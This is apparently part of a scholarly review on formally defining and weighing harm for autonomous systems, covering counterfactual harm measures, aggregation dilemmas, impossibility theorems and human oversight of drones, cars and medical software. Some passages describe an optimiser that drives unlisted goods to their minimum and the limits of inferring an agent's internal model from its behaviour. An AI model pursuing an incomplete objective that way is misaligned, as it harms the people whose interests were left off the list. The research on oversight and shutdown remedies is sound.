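*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) defines harm by two conditions. The person must end up below a *default utility*, a level of well-being that serves as the baseline. The action must also be an *actual cause* of that outcome rather than a better one, meaning that a different action would have led to a better outcome if certain other facts had stayed as they actually were. The basic definition by Richens and colleagues holds no such facts fixed and compares what happened with what would have happened under the default action.

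Failing to help is a test case for both accounts. Suppose a man considers giving his golf clubs to a friend but keeps them. The friend would have been better off with the clubs, but few people would say that the man harmed him. Richens and colleagues avoid that verdict by making "keep the clubs" the default action, and Beckers and colleagues avoid it by setting the default utility at having no clubs. With a different default, both accounts can also count withholding clubs as harm. A shop assistant who withholds clubs that a customer has paid for harms him, because the default action is to hand them over. A golfer who has bought his loyal caddy clubs every season harms him by stopping, because the caddy's default utility includes them. Both accounts give sensible answers in these cases, but only after someone has decided what the other person was entitled to.

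The accounts give different verdicts if a thief will rob the friend unless the friend is holding a golf club. For the robbery to count as harm, the default utility must be higher than the utility of being robbed. Richens and colleagues point out that the man who kept his clubs then also counts as having harmed his friend. A separate default utility for each person's conduct would avoid this, but it would come close to choosing a default action.

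Harm that another cause would have produced anyway is a harder test. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, rebels are about to kill everyone in a refugee camp. A military drone cannot tell the rebels' camp from the refugee camp next to it, and it bombs the refugees. If the default is not to attack, the basic counterfactual measure gives a harm of zero, because the rebels would have killed the same people. That result would be alarming in a targeting system. Beckers and colleagues instead hold fixed the fact that the rebels killed nobody. Under that assumption, the refugees would have lived without the bomb, so the drone harmed them.

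Richens and colleagues have a second, *path-specific* measure for such cases, which leaves out an action's effect on what other people do. Applied to the camps, it also counts the drone as having harmed the refugees. Beckers and colleagues object that a modeller who can choose which effects to leave out has too much freedom to get the desired verdict. Richens and colleagues reply with two cases that have the same causal structure. In one, a thief steals $1 and thereby prevents another thief from stealing $2. In the other, someone who cannot rescue a captive shoots him to spare him death by torture. They think people would say the thief harmed his victim and the shooter did not, so no single formula could give both verdicts.

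Holding facts fixed can also identify harm where there seems to be none. In another of their examples, an officer does not try to save a drowning soldier, and an enemy sharpshooter kills the soldier. If the officer had tried, a second sharpshooter would have killed the soldier instead. If we hold fixed that the second sharpshooter did not fire, a rescue would have succeeded, so the officer counts as having harmed a man he could not have saved. For a targeting system, missing the harm to the refugees, as the basic measure does, would be worse than making this mistake, but designers should know that each method has its own errors.

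### Choosing the default

*Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) applies its definition of harm to the two treatments, with being cured as the default utility. Treatment 2 harms the 20% of patients it kills, including those who would have died of the disease. Treatment 1 harms 16%, because 20% die after receiving it and treatment 2 would have saved four fifths of them. The table compares these results with those from Richens and colleagues' measure under three default actions. The table assumes that the patients' three traits are independent.

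| Baseline | Harm of no treatment | Harm of treatment 1 | Harm of treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default action: no treatment | 0 | 0 | 10% |
| Default action: treatment 1 | 30% | 0 | 16% |
| Default action: treatment 2 | 40% | 16% | 0 |
| Default utility: being cured | 46% | 16% | 20% |

A default action never causes harm compared with itself, so a harm-averse program chooses treatment 2 over treatment 1 if treatment 2 is the default. Whoever sets the default can therefore reverse the program's decision even when the patients, the survival rates and λ stay the same.

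Beckers and colleagues object to "no treatment" as the default because a doctor who treated nobody would then harm nobody, which would make treating nobody preferable to treatment 2. That follows for a program that only minimises harm. A program that maximises harm-penalised utility also counts the lives that treatment 2 saves, so it would rank treating nobody above treatment 2 only if λ were above 3.

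Their objection to using standard practice as the default is stronger. If a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient dies of a rare allergic reaction, the doctor's action matches the default, so the measured harm is zero. Richens and colleagues answer that the default is only a baseline and implies no moral approval. To find out whether the drug harmed the patient, one compares it with no treatment. To find out whether a doctor harmed a patient by not giving treatment 1, one compares the omission with giving it, which yields an expected harm of 30%. The same omission by a passer-by with no duty of care has a harm of zero.

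This works for judging an event afterwards, when people can ask several questions about it. A machine that has to act needs one baseline, or a rule for combining several. For software that adapts a patient's treatment over time, Richens and colleagues suggest using standard treatment rules as the baseline, with a penalty at each step if the patient does worse than under those rules. They sketch this for treating depression but do not test it. Such software would add no extra penalty for the harms of standard care. The choice of baseline also matters for a missile-defence system. A failure to intercept is a missed benefit if the system's default is to hold fire, but a harm that weighs 1 + λ times as much if the default is to intercept. Under the Dutch defence proposal, the legislature would choose the default.

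The choice of default utility can also change the decision. Beckers and colleagues compare a medicine that keeps a patient stable (utility 0.5) with surgery that cures the patient completely (utility 1) but carries a small risk of death (utility 0). Suppose the risk is 2%. If the default is full health, the medicine has a harm of 0.5 and surgery has an expected harm of 0.02, so minimising harm favours surgery. If the patient has become used to the medicine and the default is 0.5, the medicine has no harm and surgery has an expected harm of 0.01. Minimising harm then favours the medicine, although surgery has almost twice the expected utility.

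Whether a harm is justified can also depend on which options the model includes. In Beckers and colleagues' example of a self-driving car, a stationary vehicle blocks the road eight seconds ahead, and the car steers into a safety fence, slightly injuring its driver, Bob. If the default utility is being uninjured, their definition counts this as harm even if the car's only alternative was to do nothing. Doing nothing would have led to a collision that injured Bob more severely, so the manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified. Bob replies that the car should have alerted him, since he could have swerved around the obstacle. The manufacturer had left that option out because it assumed drivers need ten seconds to react. If Bob is right about his driving, the manufacturer's defence fails, but nobody could discover this from a model that omits the option of alerting him.

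### What data cannot settle

Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without treatment. A perfect randomised trial would show survival rates of 50% without treatment and 80% with either treatment. It would not show how many of the 20% who die after treatment would have recovered untreated, so the harm could be anywhere from 0 to 20%. Because this range is the same for both treatments, knowing that treatment 1 is harmless requires understanding how it works.

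Richens and colleagues acknowledge that the true causal model is unlikely to be available in complex settings. They propose using the upper end of the range in place of the unknown harm, which guarantees that the program never accepts a worse ratio of harm to benefit than its designers intended. But this removes the distinction that motivated the measure, because it assigns both treatments a harm of 20%. With λ above 1.5, the program would withhold treatment 1 even though it harms nobody.

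Researchers in precision medicine, which tries to fit treatments to individual patients, disagree about the same problem. According to Beckers and colleagues, Dawid and Senn defend the usual rule of treating whenever the average effect is positive. Mueller and Pearl want harm to weigh more than benefit, which amounts to choosing a λ above 0. Treatment 2 passes the usual rule but fails Mueller and Pearl's if λ is more than 3. Dawid and Senn's rule is more practical because it can be applied using trial data alone. Mueller and Pearl's rule better reflects the principle of first doing no harm, but it depends on a quantity that trial data alone may barely narrow down.

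People who test an AI system from the outside face a similar limit. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, consider a system that maximises expected utility according to an internal causal model and correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the environment where testers observe it. They show that the testers can calculate a range for the harm that the system's model attributes to a decision, but in general not the exact amount. For example, two systems that maximise survival could behave identically, both giving treatment 2, even though one system's model implies that the treatment harms nobody and the other's implies that it harms 20% of patients.

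Bellot and colleagues also show that if part of a system's environment changes in a completely unknown way, the system's earlier behaviour does not rule out any decision it might make afterwards. Knowing more specifically how the environment changed can narrow the possibilities. The researchers conclude that designing and inferring world models is important for safety. An inspector checking whether a medical or military system counts harm correctly would therefore need to examine its causal assumptions as well as its test results.

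## Mathematical limits on a single harm function

A system could predict every consequence of its actions correctly and still lack a satisfactory way to rank them, partly for mathematical reasons.

### Many small harms against one death

A harm function can add harms up, or it can give some of them absolute priority. Both methods lead to conclusions that few people accept. Let c be the cost of one injury and D the cost of one death:

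- Adding: n·c > D as soon as n > D/c.
- Absolute priority: (10⁻⁹, 0) is worse than (0, n) for every n.

Each pair in the second line lists the chance that someone dies, followed by the number of injuries that are certain to occur. The program compares the injury numbers only if the chances of death are equal.

If the program adds up harms using finite penalties, enough injuries will always outweigh a death. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a function that deducts 10 points for an injury and 100 for a death, so ten injuries are as bad as one death. A larger penalty for a death only increases the number of injuries needed to equal it. If avoiding death has absolute priority instead, the program would injure a million people to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of a single death.

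The Munich planner adds its risk terms, so many small risks can outweigh a large one. The Dutch two-stage rule for cars gives severe injury and death absolute priority over minor injury, but adds up harms within each group.

In *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices* (2010), Marc Fleurbaey and Bertil Tungodden show that this dilemma does not depend on these particular formulas. Suppose we deny that a tiny gain to sufficiently many well-off people can justify a much larger sacrifice by the worst-off. Suppose we also accept *replication invariance*, which means that a ranking stays the same if we copy every person the same number of times. We must then give full priority to the worst-off, even when a tiny gain for them means large losses for any number of other people.

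*The tyranny puzzle in welfare economics* (Cowell, Fleurbaey and Tungodden, 2010) reports a questionnaire study in which a majority of participants rejected both results. The study is about welfare economics, not injuries, but it should worry anyone who fits a goal function to the public's choices, because people's answers may follow principles that no single function can satisfy together.

### Scores with more than one number

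No single score can give one goal absolute priority over another once risk is involved. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, trace this limit to continuity, one of the four assumptions behind the classic theorem that consistent preferences amount to maximising an expected score. Continuity requires that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y. The paper's "Safety First" axiom contradicts this by describing an outcome so bad that any chance of it makes an option worse than every safe option. If Z is such an outcome and X and Y are safe, every gamble that could lead to Z is worse than Y.

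Preferences that meet the other three assumptions can still be scored, but with a list of numbers, or vector, which the program compares in order from first to last. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that two numbers are enough when there is one kind of unsafe outcome. The first represents the probability of safety, and the second ranks options that are equally safe. Shakerinava and colleagues also extend the result to sequences of decisions.

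This method can avoid the random choices that the more usual approach, capping the average risk, sometimes favours. If a vehicle may run an average risk of 1%, and its fast route has a risk of 2% and its slow route has none, the cap favours tossing a coin between the routes. With a vector score, under the standard assumption that later rewards count for less, there is always a best policy that involves no randomness and works from every starting point.

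The disadvantage of a vector score is that its second number would hardly ever matter, because two estimated risks of death are almost never exactly equal. If one route has an estimated risk of 1.00 in a billion and another has 1.01, the program takes the first route, however many people that would injure, even though the difference is probably an error in the world model. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that vector scores suit only objectives that cannot be traded off, which may be less common in practice.

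The philosopher Michael Huemer raised a similar objection in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (2010), warning that absolute priorities in ethics may become irrelevant to decisions, absurdly demanding or paradoxical under uncertainty. *Moral priorities under risk* (2020) defends absolute priorities and argues that theories that include them can give satisfactory guidance in risky situations.

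### Thresholds, caps and large finite weights

One compromise is to ignore any risk of death below a threshold, such as one in a million. This handles the one-in-a-billion case, but the result depends on how designers divide the risks. If an action exposes each of 1,000 people to an independent 1-in-2-million risk of death, every individual risk falls below the threshold, yet the chance that somebody dies is about 1 in 2,000. Barrington discusses this problem as "partition sensitivity" in *Deontological decision theory* (2022).

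Designers might instead treat two risks as equal when they differ by less than a set margin. An invented example shows why this is worse:

| Option | Risk of death, per million | Certain injuries |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0.8 | 1 |
| C | 1.6 | 0 |

With a margin of 1 per million, the program ranks B above A and C above B because they cause fewer injuries, but it ranks A above C because A is safer, so it has no best option. Designers can remove this cycle by measuring the margin from the safest option available. The program then chooses B from the full list but switches to C if A is unavailable, even though it would not have chosen A. A fixed threshold of 1 per million gives B in both cases, so it is the better rule if designers apply it to the combined risk to everyone.

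Another compromise is to cap the total harm score for injuries. Suppose a death scores 100 and *n* injuries score 50·*n*/(*n* + 5), which rises towards 50 without reaching it. No number of injuries can then outweigh a certain death, and a one-in-a-billion chance of death scores far less than a single injury. This avoids both extremes, but it has odd effects in large accidents. Fifty injuries score 45.5 and 5,000 score just under 50, so the program would choose to injure 5,000 people rather than injure 50 and accept a 5% chance of one death.

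The cap also violates replication invariance. A 20% chance of one death has a harm score of 20 and five injuries have a score of 25, so the program accepts the risk of death. If ten such choices are decided together, the ten risks of death score 200 and the fifty injuries score 45.5, so the program chooses the injuries.

A plain sum of harms with a large weight on death may be good enough for a single decision by a car. If the car could injure at most 50 people and a death counts as much as 1,000 injuries, no possible number of injuries outweighs a certain death. A one-in-a-billion chance of death counts as only a millionth of an injury. This works because a single decision can injure only a limited number of people. Over a year's traffic, injuries can exceed 1,000, and an authority that sets the weight would have to accept one more death to prevent them.

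### Attributes that nobody listed

The discussion so far assumes that the function includes every harm that matters. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyzes a function that leaves some out. In its model, people care about several attributes of the world, but the function given to the machine lists only some of them. Limited resources force trade-offs between attributes, and the machine raises its score as far as possible. The paper proves that if the world then settles into a final state, every unlisted attribute is at its minimum, because otherwise the machine could lower an unlisted attribute further to raise a listed one.

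As an illustration, suppose people share 12 units of a resource among three goods, and each good is worth the square root of its amount. The best split is 4 units each, for a total value of 6. The machine's function lists only the first two goods, and the world starts with most of the resource in the third:

| Amounts of the three goods | Listed score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 8 | 2.83 | 5.66 |
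| 3, 3, 6 | 3.46 | 5.91 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 5, 5, 2 | 4.47 | 5.89 |
| 6, 6, 0 | 4.90 | 4.90 |

The machine does good at first, but its own score does not show when it begins to do damage. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find the same pattern in their example of a system that recommends content. The designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, but include only two of these in the system's objective. Whichever two they include, the true value eventually falls.

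In the example with 12 units, the loss is limited because the third good cannot be worth less than zero. If each good is instead worth the logarithm of its amount, which might suit goods people cannot live without, the loss has no limit. The best split is then worth 4.16, but the total falls to about −1 when only 0.01 units of the third good remain, and to about −10 when only a millionth of a unit remains.

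Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives general conditions under which the true value ends up below any given level, regardless of which incomplete list of attributes the designers chose. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to states that are either impossible or worse than any given level. This typically happens when each further unit of a good is worth less or takes more to produce than the last. Second, at least one unlisted attribute must be able to fall far enough.

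Having few options limits the damage a machine can do. A planner that picks one of several hundred trajectories for the next few seconds cannot do worse than the worst trajectory on its list. But leaving out an attribute still amounts to giving it a weight of zero. The Munich planner's risk cost leaves out property damage, so the planner would choose a trajectory with slightly less risk no matter how much property it damaged. A small weight for property damage would have avoided this.

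### Limiting impact and updating the function

The first of two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine is to forbid the machine to change anything that is not on its list. Every gain in the listed score is then a real gain. If the goods start at 1, 3 and 8 units, the machine can move to 2, 2 and 8, which raises the true value from 5.56 to 5.66, but it must stop there. The remedy is safe but gives up most of the possible benefit. It is also hard to implement, because designers would have to protect attributes they have not identified.

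The other remedy is for people to regularly update the list or switch the machine off. Without further assumptions, this guarantees nothing, because the machine might destroy much of an unlisted good for a tiny gain in a listed one before anyone reacts. The best guarantee then comes from switching it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the machine wastes nothing, so whatever it takes from unlisted goods goes into listed ones.

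People should then list the attributes for which a little more is currently worth the most relative to the resources it uses. At 2, 2 and 8 units, these are the first two goods, since a little more of either is worth twice as much as a little more of the third. At 4, 4 and 4 units, a little more of any of the three is worth the same, and people should stop the machine. If they also ban changes to unlisted attributes, and repeatedly list the attributes with the highest and lowest marginal value, the process converges on the best possible state.

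These results support the Dutch plan to revise goal functions through a feedback loop, but such revision requires more than the plan provides. People must notice changes in attributes they left off the list, know how much those attributes matter, and act before the machine has had much effect. A legislature that reviews a goal function every few years could do this for slow changes, but nobody can do it during a missile attack. Human-before-the-loop control therefore has to rely mainly on limiting impact, for example by restricting where and for how long a weapon may operate.

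### Why some orderings cannot exist

Even a complete list of attributes may not allow a satisfactory ranking. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, draws on the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius's work in population ethics, which compares populations that differ in size and well-being. One of Arrhenius's theorems involves four populations, here with invented numbers:

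| Population | Members and their level of well-being |
|---|---|
| A | 10 people at 100 |
| B | 10 people at 101 and 1,000 people at 1 |
| C | 1,010 people at 2 |
| D | 1,010 people at 3 |

Four conditions, each plausible by itself, rank them in a circle:

- *Dominance addition*: B is at least as good as A, because everyone in A gains and the extra people have lives worth living.
- *Inequality aversion*: C is at least as good as B, because it is perfectly equal. The condition requires this once the worse-off group in B is large enough.
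- *Egalitarian dominance*: D is better than C, because the two are equally large and everyone in D is better off.
- *Quality*: A is at least as good as D, because some population with excellent lives must be at least as good as any population whose lives are barely worth living.

Together the four principles imply that D is better than itself, so no complete ordering satisfies all of them. Eckersley argues that systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives, such as autonomous weapons or software that allocates medical care, should therefore not use a complete ordering. He thinks learning the function from people doesn't help, because people hold the conflicting principles. He also expects similar theorems for other competing goals, such as freedom and fairness, but doesn't prove them.

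Eckersley argues that these tensions already affect decisions by bureaucracies and decision-support software. The argument is a response to the objection that a car or a missile-defence system never has to compare populations of different sizes, which Eckersley calls "small-scale evasion".

The reply succeeds against Arrhenius's theorem because the circle needs the step from 10 people to 1,010. If the same 1,010 people exist under every option, a harm function can rank the options by the sum of the square roots of everyone's well-being. An option then ranks higher if it makes everyone better off or divides the same total more equally. The function can also keep the population fixed when people die, by counting deaths as losses to people who already exist. The reply fails for a health system that weighs fertility treatment against other care, because that system's decisions affect who will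 exist. It also doesn't resolve the conflict between many injuries and one death, which arises even in a fixed population.

Aliman and Kester agree with Eckersley that functions that score only outcomes are a safety risk. But they claim that the theorems do not apply to augmented utilitarianism, because it scores transitions between states and accounts for the mental states of the people judging them. In their example, people today would find it repugnant to exchange a flourishing population for a vast one with lives barely worth living. People already living in the vast population might find the reverse exchange repugnant, since reaching the smaller population could involve a genocide.

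This shows that a ranking can reasonably depend on the starting point, which Arrhenius's conditions leave out. But the conflict remains when the starting point is fixed. If a government could bring about any of the four populations by equally acceptable means, its function would still rank the four transitions, and someone could apply the same four conditions to them. The function avoids the conflict only because it describes people's judgements and is not claimed to satisfy the conditions.

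Scoring transitions also creates a risk. People might approve each step from A to B, B to C, and C to D, but reject a direct move from A to D. A system that scored each step separately would take them to D anyway. Designers would have to score whole sequences of actions to prevent this.

### Partial and uncertain orderings

Eckersley's own solution is to allow uncertainty in the function's rankings. A *partial ordering* can rank one option above another, rank them equally or leave them unranked. He proves that at least two comparisons in a circle must be left unranked. If only B and C are unranked, the other comparisons still put B above A, A above D and D above C, which implies that B ranks above C.

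The function can also give a probability that one option is better than another. Any complete ordering breaks at least one condition in the circle, so with *n* conditions, the probabilities of breaking each one must add up to at least 1. At least one condition therefore has a probability of 1/*n* or more of being broken. With four conditions, that probability is at least 25%.

Alexy's Pareto test is already a partial ordering. Designers could rank more options by using a range of weights instead of an exact weight. In the invented figures for the UN compound, automatic mode was better than ceasing fire as long as a refugee's injury counted less than six times as much as a soldier's. A legislature that agreed only on a weight between 2 and 5 could still rank automatic mode higher. A range of 4 to 8 would leave the two options unranked.

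The system still needs a way to act when its options are unranked. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, objects that incomplete preferences do not support choosing a most preferred outcome. Eckersley lists possible fallbacks, including doing nothing, asking a person, choosing at random and searching for a better action, and concedes that none is ideal. There may not be time to ask a person, and doing nothing may be one of the unranked options. The fallback would determine what the system does in the hardest cases, so the people who set the weights should choose it too.

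### Acting under moral uncertainty

Recent research applies the same idea to uncertainty about which ethical theory is right. One method gives each theory a *moral credence*, a degree of belief in it, and combines the theories' verdicts according to these credences. *Accounting for Context* (2026) examines how the credences should change with the situation, using the example of a robot in a burning hospital in a country under blockade. Letting credences vary is more realistic than fixing them, but designers must then specify how each feature of the situation changes them. Eckersley objects that combining theories by probability or by vote still requires an exchange rate between them, and that it does not escape the impossibility theorems.

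Kolker and colleagues avoid a common scale by using only each theory's rankings of plans and outcomes. Their planner evaluates each plan in retrospect from every possible outcome. A plan faces an objection under a theory if another plan could have led to a better outcome and also ranked higher beforehand. A company that researches a drug with a 50% chance of saving lives would therefore face no objection if the research failed, but a company that made a beauty product instead would face one. The planner weights each objection by the probability of the outcome that leads to it and selects the plan with the lowest total.

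They tested it on a dilemma about Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could steal some from Carla, who also needs it. Without insulin, Hal has a 60% chance of dying in each ten-minute step and Carla has a 10% chance. When both lives had equal rank, the planner chose the theft. When Carla's life had priority, the planner made Hal wait at home because it allowed no risk to her. Ranking one theory above another therefore brings back the problem of absolute priority.

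Adding a rule against stealing did not change the plan when both lives had equal rank, but it raised the total of objections from 0.109 to 0.237. An investigator could use this total to judge how contestable a decision was. It does not measure how serious the objections are, because a theory's objection to a slightly worse outcome is the same as its objection to a much worse one.

The test problem had only 286 combinations of state and time. Kolker and colleagues expect the computation to grow exponentially and recommend the planner for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny. A designer could use the planner to examine a few difficult cases before deployment, but it is not ready to choose among responses to dozens of incoming drones.

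## How the cases compare in complex situations

The table sets the six attempts side by side.

| Case | Who sets the values | What counts as harm | How harms combine | Proportionality | Subsidiarity | What researchers tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch defence proposal | Legislature and commander | Whatever the goal function lists, including the act itself | Weighted sum, with optional red lines | People weigh the mission's value; no formula | The system compares the plans it can generate | Ways of sharing decisions, in simulated hospitals |
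| Logic and law (ONERA, Alexy) | Designers; judges | Bad facts without amounts; interference with a right | An ordering; a quotient of ratings | Less or similar importance; a result of 1 or below | Absent from the logic; a Pareto test in law | An invented dilemma; past court cases |
| Targeting | Lawmakers and commanders | Expected harm to civilians | An estimate against a limit | The limit rises with the target's value, except in casualty cut-offs | The governor searches, but stops at the first acceptable attack | The governor in simulation; experts' judgements |
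| Munich planner | Its developers, until society agrees | Risk of serious injury | Weighted sum of four principles | Time and comfort against risk, below a cap | Compares all generated trajectories | 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios |
| Dutch function for cars | 89 participants, mostly students | Physical, psychological and environmental harm, adjusted for age, blame and legality | Severe physical harm first, then weights | Absent, since no attribute covers the journey's purpose | Strict for severe physical harm | Fit to the participants' own choices |
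| Drug dose | Whoever picks the default and λ | Doing worse than under the default | Expected harm times λ, subtracted from utility | A minimum ratio of benefit to harm | Rejects avoidable harm that brings no gain | A calculation from published trials |

Designers can estimate how likely a harm is and how severe it would be, using crash records, drug trials or software that models explosions. The estimates are often poor, but evidence can improve them. A program can also look for a less harmful option if somebody has given it a list of options or a way to generate them. The weight given to harm relative to the aim always comes from outside the mathematics, whether it is the value a commander assigns, the λ in the drug study or the Munich planner's weight on travel time. Surveys have not supplied this weight. Experts on targeting disagreed, and the weights from the Dutch car study only compare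 harms with each other.

### What complexity adds

In a complex situation, some harms will be missing from the list. *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (Rakow, Collenette and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of cyclists who feel intimidated by automated cars that pass them closely but legally. Designers who show people such scenes in different weather and light may learn that splashed water, noise and blocked views matter too. A function that includes only the risk of collision gives a perfect score to a pass that soaks the cyclist. If the car recorded only distance and speed, nobody could work out afterwards why the cyclist complained.

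Safety engineers have traditionally focused on physical harm to people, property and the environment. Fearnley, Cairns and Stoneham (2025), in *Risk of What?*, report growing pressure to widen the definition of harm for AI, particularly to include harms that reinforce existing social disadvantage. Lists of harms also go out of date. According to *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024), the harms of new technologies can be expected to change as people find new uses and misuses for them and as attitudes shift. Omitting a harm can have serious consequences, because a machine that optimises hard tends to sacrifice whatever its objective function leaves out.

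The effect of an action may also depend on how others react. Rakow and colleagues describe two vehicles that reach a narrowing road at the same moment, each with the goals of proceeding and avoiding a collision. Suppose that a car gains 1 point for going first and loses 100 for a collision. Going first then has a positive expected score only if the probability that the other vehicle yields is above 100/101, or about 99%. Two cars that run the same program and estimate a lower probability will both wait. A human driver who knows that the car always waits has no reason to yield to it, so the car's low estimate becomes accurate. Changing the weights would not help much here, because the best action for each vehicle depends on the other's prediction of what it will do.

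Perception errors can cause a system to violate even a hard constraint. The counter-drone system in the UN compound is not allowed to attack drones flying above people. Suppose ten of the incoming drones are above refugees, the system has a 5% chance of missing the people under each one, independently of the others, and it fires at every drone it considers clear. The probability that it fires at least once above people is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, and its log would record no violation because it had classified those drones as clear.

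Finally, the number of possible action sequences soon exceeds what anyone can test. A system with 10 options at each of 12 steps has a trillion sequences. At a thousand tests per second, trying them all would take about 32 years, even for a single starting situation in which nobody else does anything unexpected. Rakow and colleagues suggest finding conflicts between values through reachability analysis, a systematic search through the states a system could get into. This checks far more possibilities than individual tests, but they concede that traffic is so complex that the model being searched must remain abstract.

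### When the model does not cover the situation

When the model does not cover a situation, Elands and colleagues want the operator to take over and decide whether to continue. They also want people to extend the goal function and the world model when new risks appear, "if necessary and if possible".

Elands and colleagues end their compound scenario with a case of this kind. The counter-drone system is running on automatic when refugees who have reached safety report that the insurgents are gathering heavy vehicles, including rocket artillery, in the village. The paper leaves open whether the commander should stop countering the incoming drones and send her drone to watch the village.

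The counter-drone system could not have raised the problem, because the news arrived by word of mouth while the system continued to score drones as its designers intended. A goal function returns a number for any input it can read, even in a situation nobody anticipated, so detecting a gap requires a separate mechanism. Rakow and colleagues distinguish conflicts that exist from conflicts that exist according to the machine's information. Their prototype car is designed to save time and avoid distressing cyclists, but it cannot detect distress, so it passes too closely and registers no conflict.

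Even a good gap detector could raise mostly false alarms if gaps are rare. Suppose the model fails to cover one situation in 1,000, and the detector recognises 90% of these gaps but also raises a false alarm in 1% of ordinary situations. In 100,000 situations, it would raise 90 justified alarms and 999 false ones, and miss 10 gaps. About eleven in twelve alarms would be false, so an operator would probably start to ignore them.

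The operator also needs time, and lack of time was the reason for fixing the values beforehand. The machine has to detect the gap and explain it, and the person has to understand the situation, decide and act, all before the harm occurs. Rakow and colleagues propose a component that estimates the last moment when a person's answer would still be useful and prepares a fallback manoeuvre in case none arrives. This is sensible, but the fallback also depends on values that somebody fixed in advance, for the same situations that the model was supposed to leave to people.

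People also find it hard to supervise a machine for long periods. One of the 18 experts interviewed for *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, a traffic psychologist, warned that attention declines when people only watch. Another wanted drivers to have enough warning to regain their grasp of the situation. Drivers can also use a handover meant for gaps in the model to get around a limit that designers set on purpose. In the interviews, the experts were shown a video of an automated car stuck behind a slow cyclist on a road where a double yellow line forbids overtaking, while its passenger was on the way to an important meeting. Five experts described the driver taking control to overtake.

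*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) studies how drivers and automation divide control during dangerous overtaking manoeuvres in a driving simulator. It compares haptic shared control, in which both act on the steering wheel, with traded control, in which one hands over to the other. It combines questionnaires with measurements of behaviour, which is wise because participants in TNO's triage experiment felt about equally in control no matter what the software agent was allowed to do.

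The takeover rule makes most sense for gaps that open slowly. The commander probably has a few minutes to think about the artillery, and she can switch the counter-drone system off or change its settings. If a gap opens and closes within seconds, the rule gives no protection, and the team has to rely on a fallback and on limits to where the system may operate.

### What verification and validation can show

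Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation checks whether the specification serves its purpose. Elands and colleagues require both in every loop of their procedure. The team must measure unintentional harm and assess whether the system interprets the world correctly and finds the best available solutions. The team's approval covers only the specified mission.

Model checking, a verification method that exhaustively searches a formal model of a program, can guarantee that the program never selects an action it has classified as forbidden. In *Towards Ethical Risk Assessment of Symbiotic AI Systems with Fuzzy Rules*, Dyoub and Lisi mention earlier work that applied model checking to an autonomous aircraft whose plans involved ethical decisions. This method does not guarantee that the classification is correct, so the counter-drone system could pass and still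 fire above people it had failed to detect.

Validation usually relies on samples. If a system completes 2,000 independent scenarios without a serious failure, a tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 1 in 670. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million scenarios without a failure. Both figures assume that each kind of situation is as common in the tests as in real use. The result doesn't cover situations that nobody thought to simulate, even if they occur often.

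Simulations also tend to leave out what makes situations complex. Arkin's tests left out perception errors, and the Munich tests left out other people's reactions. Rakow and colleagues would collect scenarios in which values conflict, from analysis during design and complaints after deployment, and replay them as tests. This would stop a system from repeating known mistakes and gradually fill gaps in the collection, though complaints would add a scenario only after someone had been harmed.

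Proportionality poses a further problem for testing, because a test needs a correct answer to compare with the system's output. A simulator can show whether a car hit someone, but people have to judge whether saving two minutes justified the risk, and they may disagree. Testers can then confirm that the system applies the exchange rate between time and risk that it was given, but the people who set that rate have to decide whether it is acceptable.

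### Whether anyone can write moral judgement down

Some philosophers think that adding the missing attributes and tests would not be enough. In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), Purves, Jenkins and Strawser argue that an autonomous weapon could exercise moral judgement only if people could reduce that judgement to an exhaustive list of principles, and that people cannot do this. According to Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015), they draw on John McDowell, who wrote in 1979 that however subtle the code, cases would turn up in which "a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong". They also draw on Jonathan Dancy, who holds that moral judgement always responds to the particular case, not to general principles.

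This is an objection to using fixed weights in a goal function. A warning before an attack normally counts in the attacker's favour because it lets civilians leave, but it may count against the attacker if the only way out is a road under fire. A designer could add a term for each such combination of circumstances. However, six attributes allow 57 combinations of two or more, ten allow 1,013, and twenty allow over a million, which is too many for any choice experiment to estimate a weight for each.

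A complete list of principles would not settle the argument, because people need judgement to apply a principle, for example to recognise that harm is "excessive" or that a precaution is "feasible". Schieman, in *LAWS and the Law*, names three difficulties for a machine that has to follow the laws of war: the rules are of different kinds, the meaning of their terms varies, and following them requires global reasoning. Schieman considers the ability to follow these laws arguably necessary for any morally acceptable use of lethal autonomous weapons.

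Philosophical Disquisitions replies that machine learning could infer moral principles from many sample cases without anyone having to state them. But the trained system would still have to extend those principles to cases unlike its samples. It would also inherit any disagreement in the samples and be harder to inspect than a table of coefficients.

Another reply compares error rates. Suppose a soldier with sound moral judgement selects a morally inappropriate target 20% of the time because of slowness and factual mistakes, while a machine without moral judgement does so 5% of the time. Purves and colleagues accept that machines may make fewer mistakes of fact and execution, but object that machines would still not act for the right moral reasons. For the people near the target, the error rate surely matters more than the reasons. With these figures, the machine does less harm unless its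 errors are on average more than four times as serious as the soldier's. That could happen if its rare failures included attacks that no soldier would carry out.

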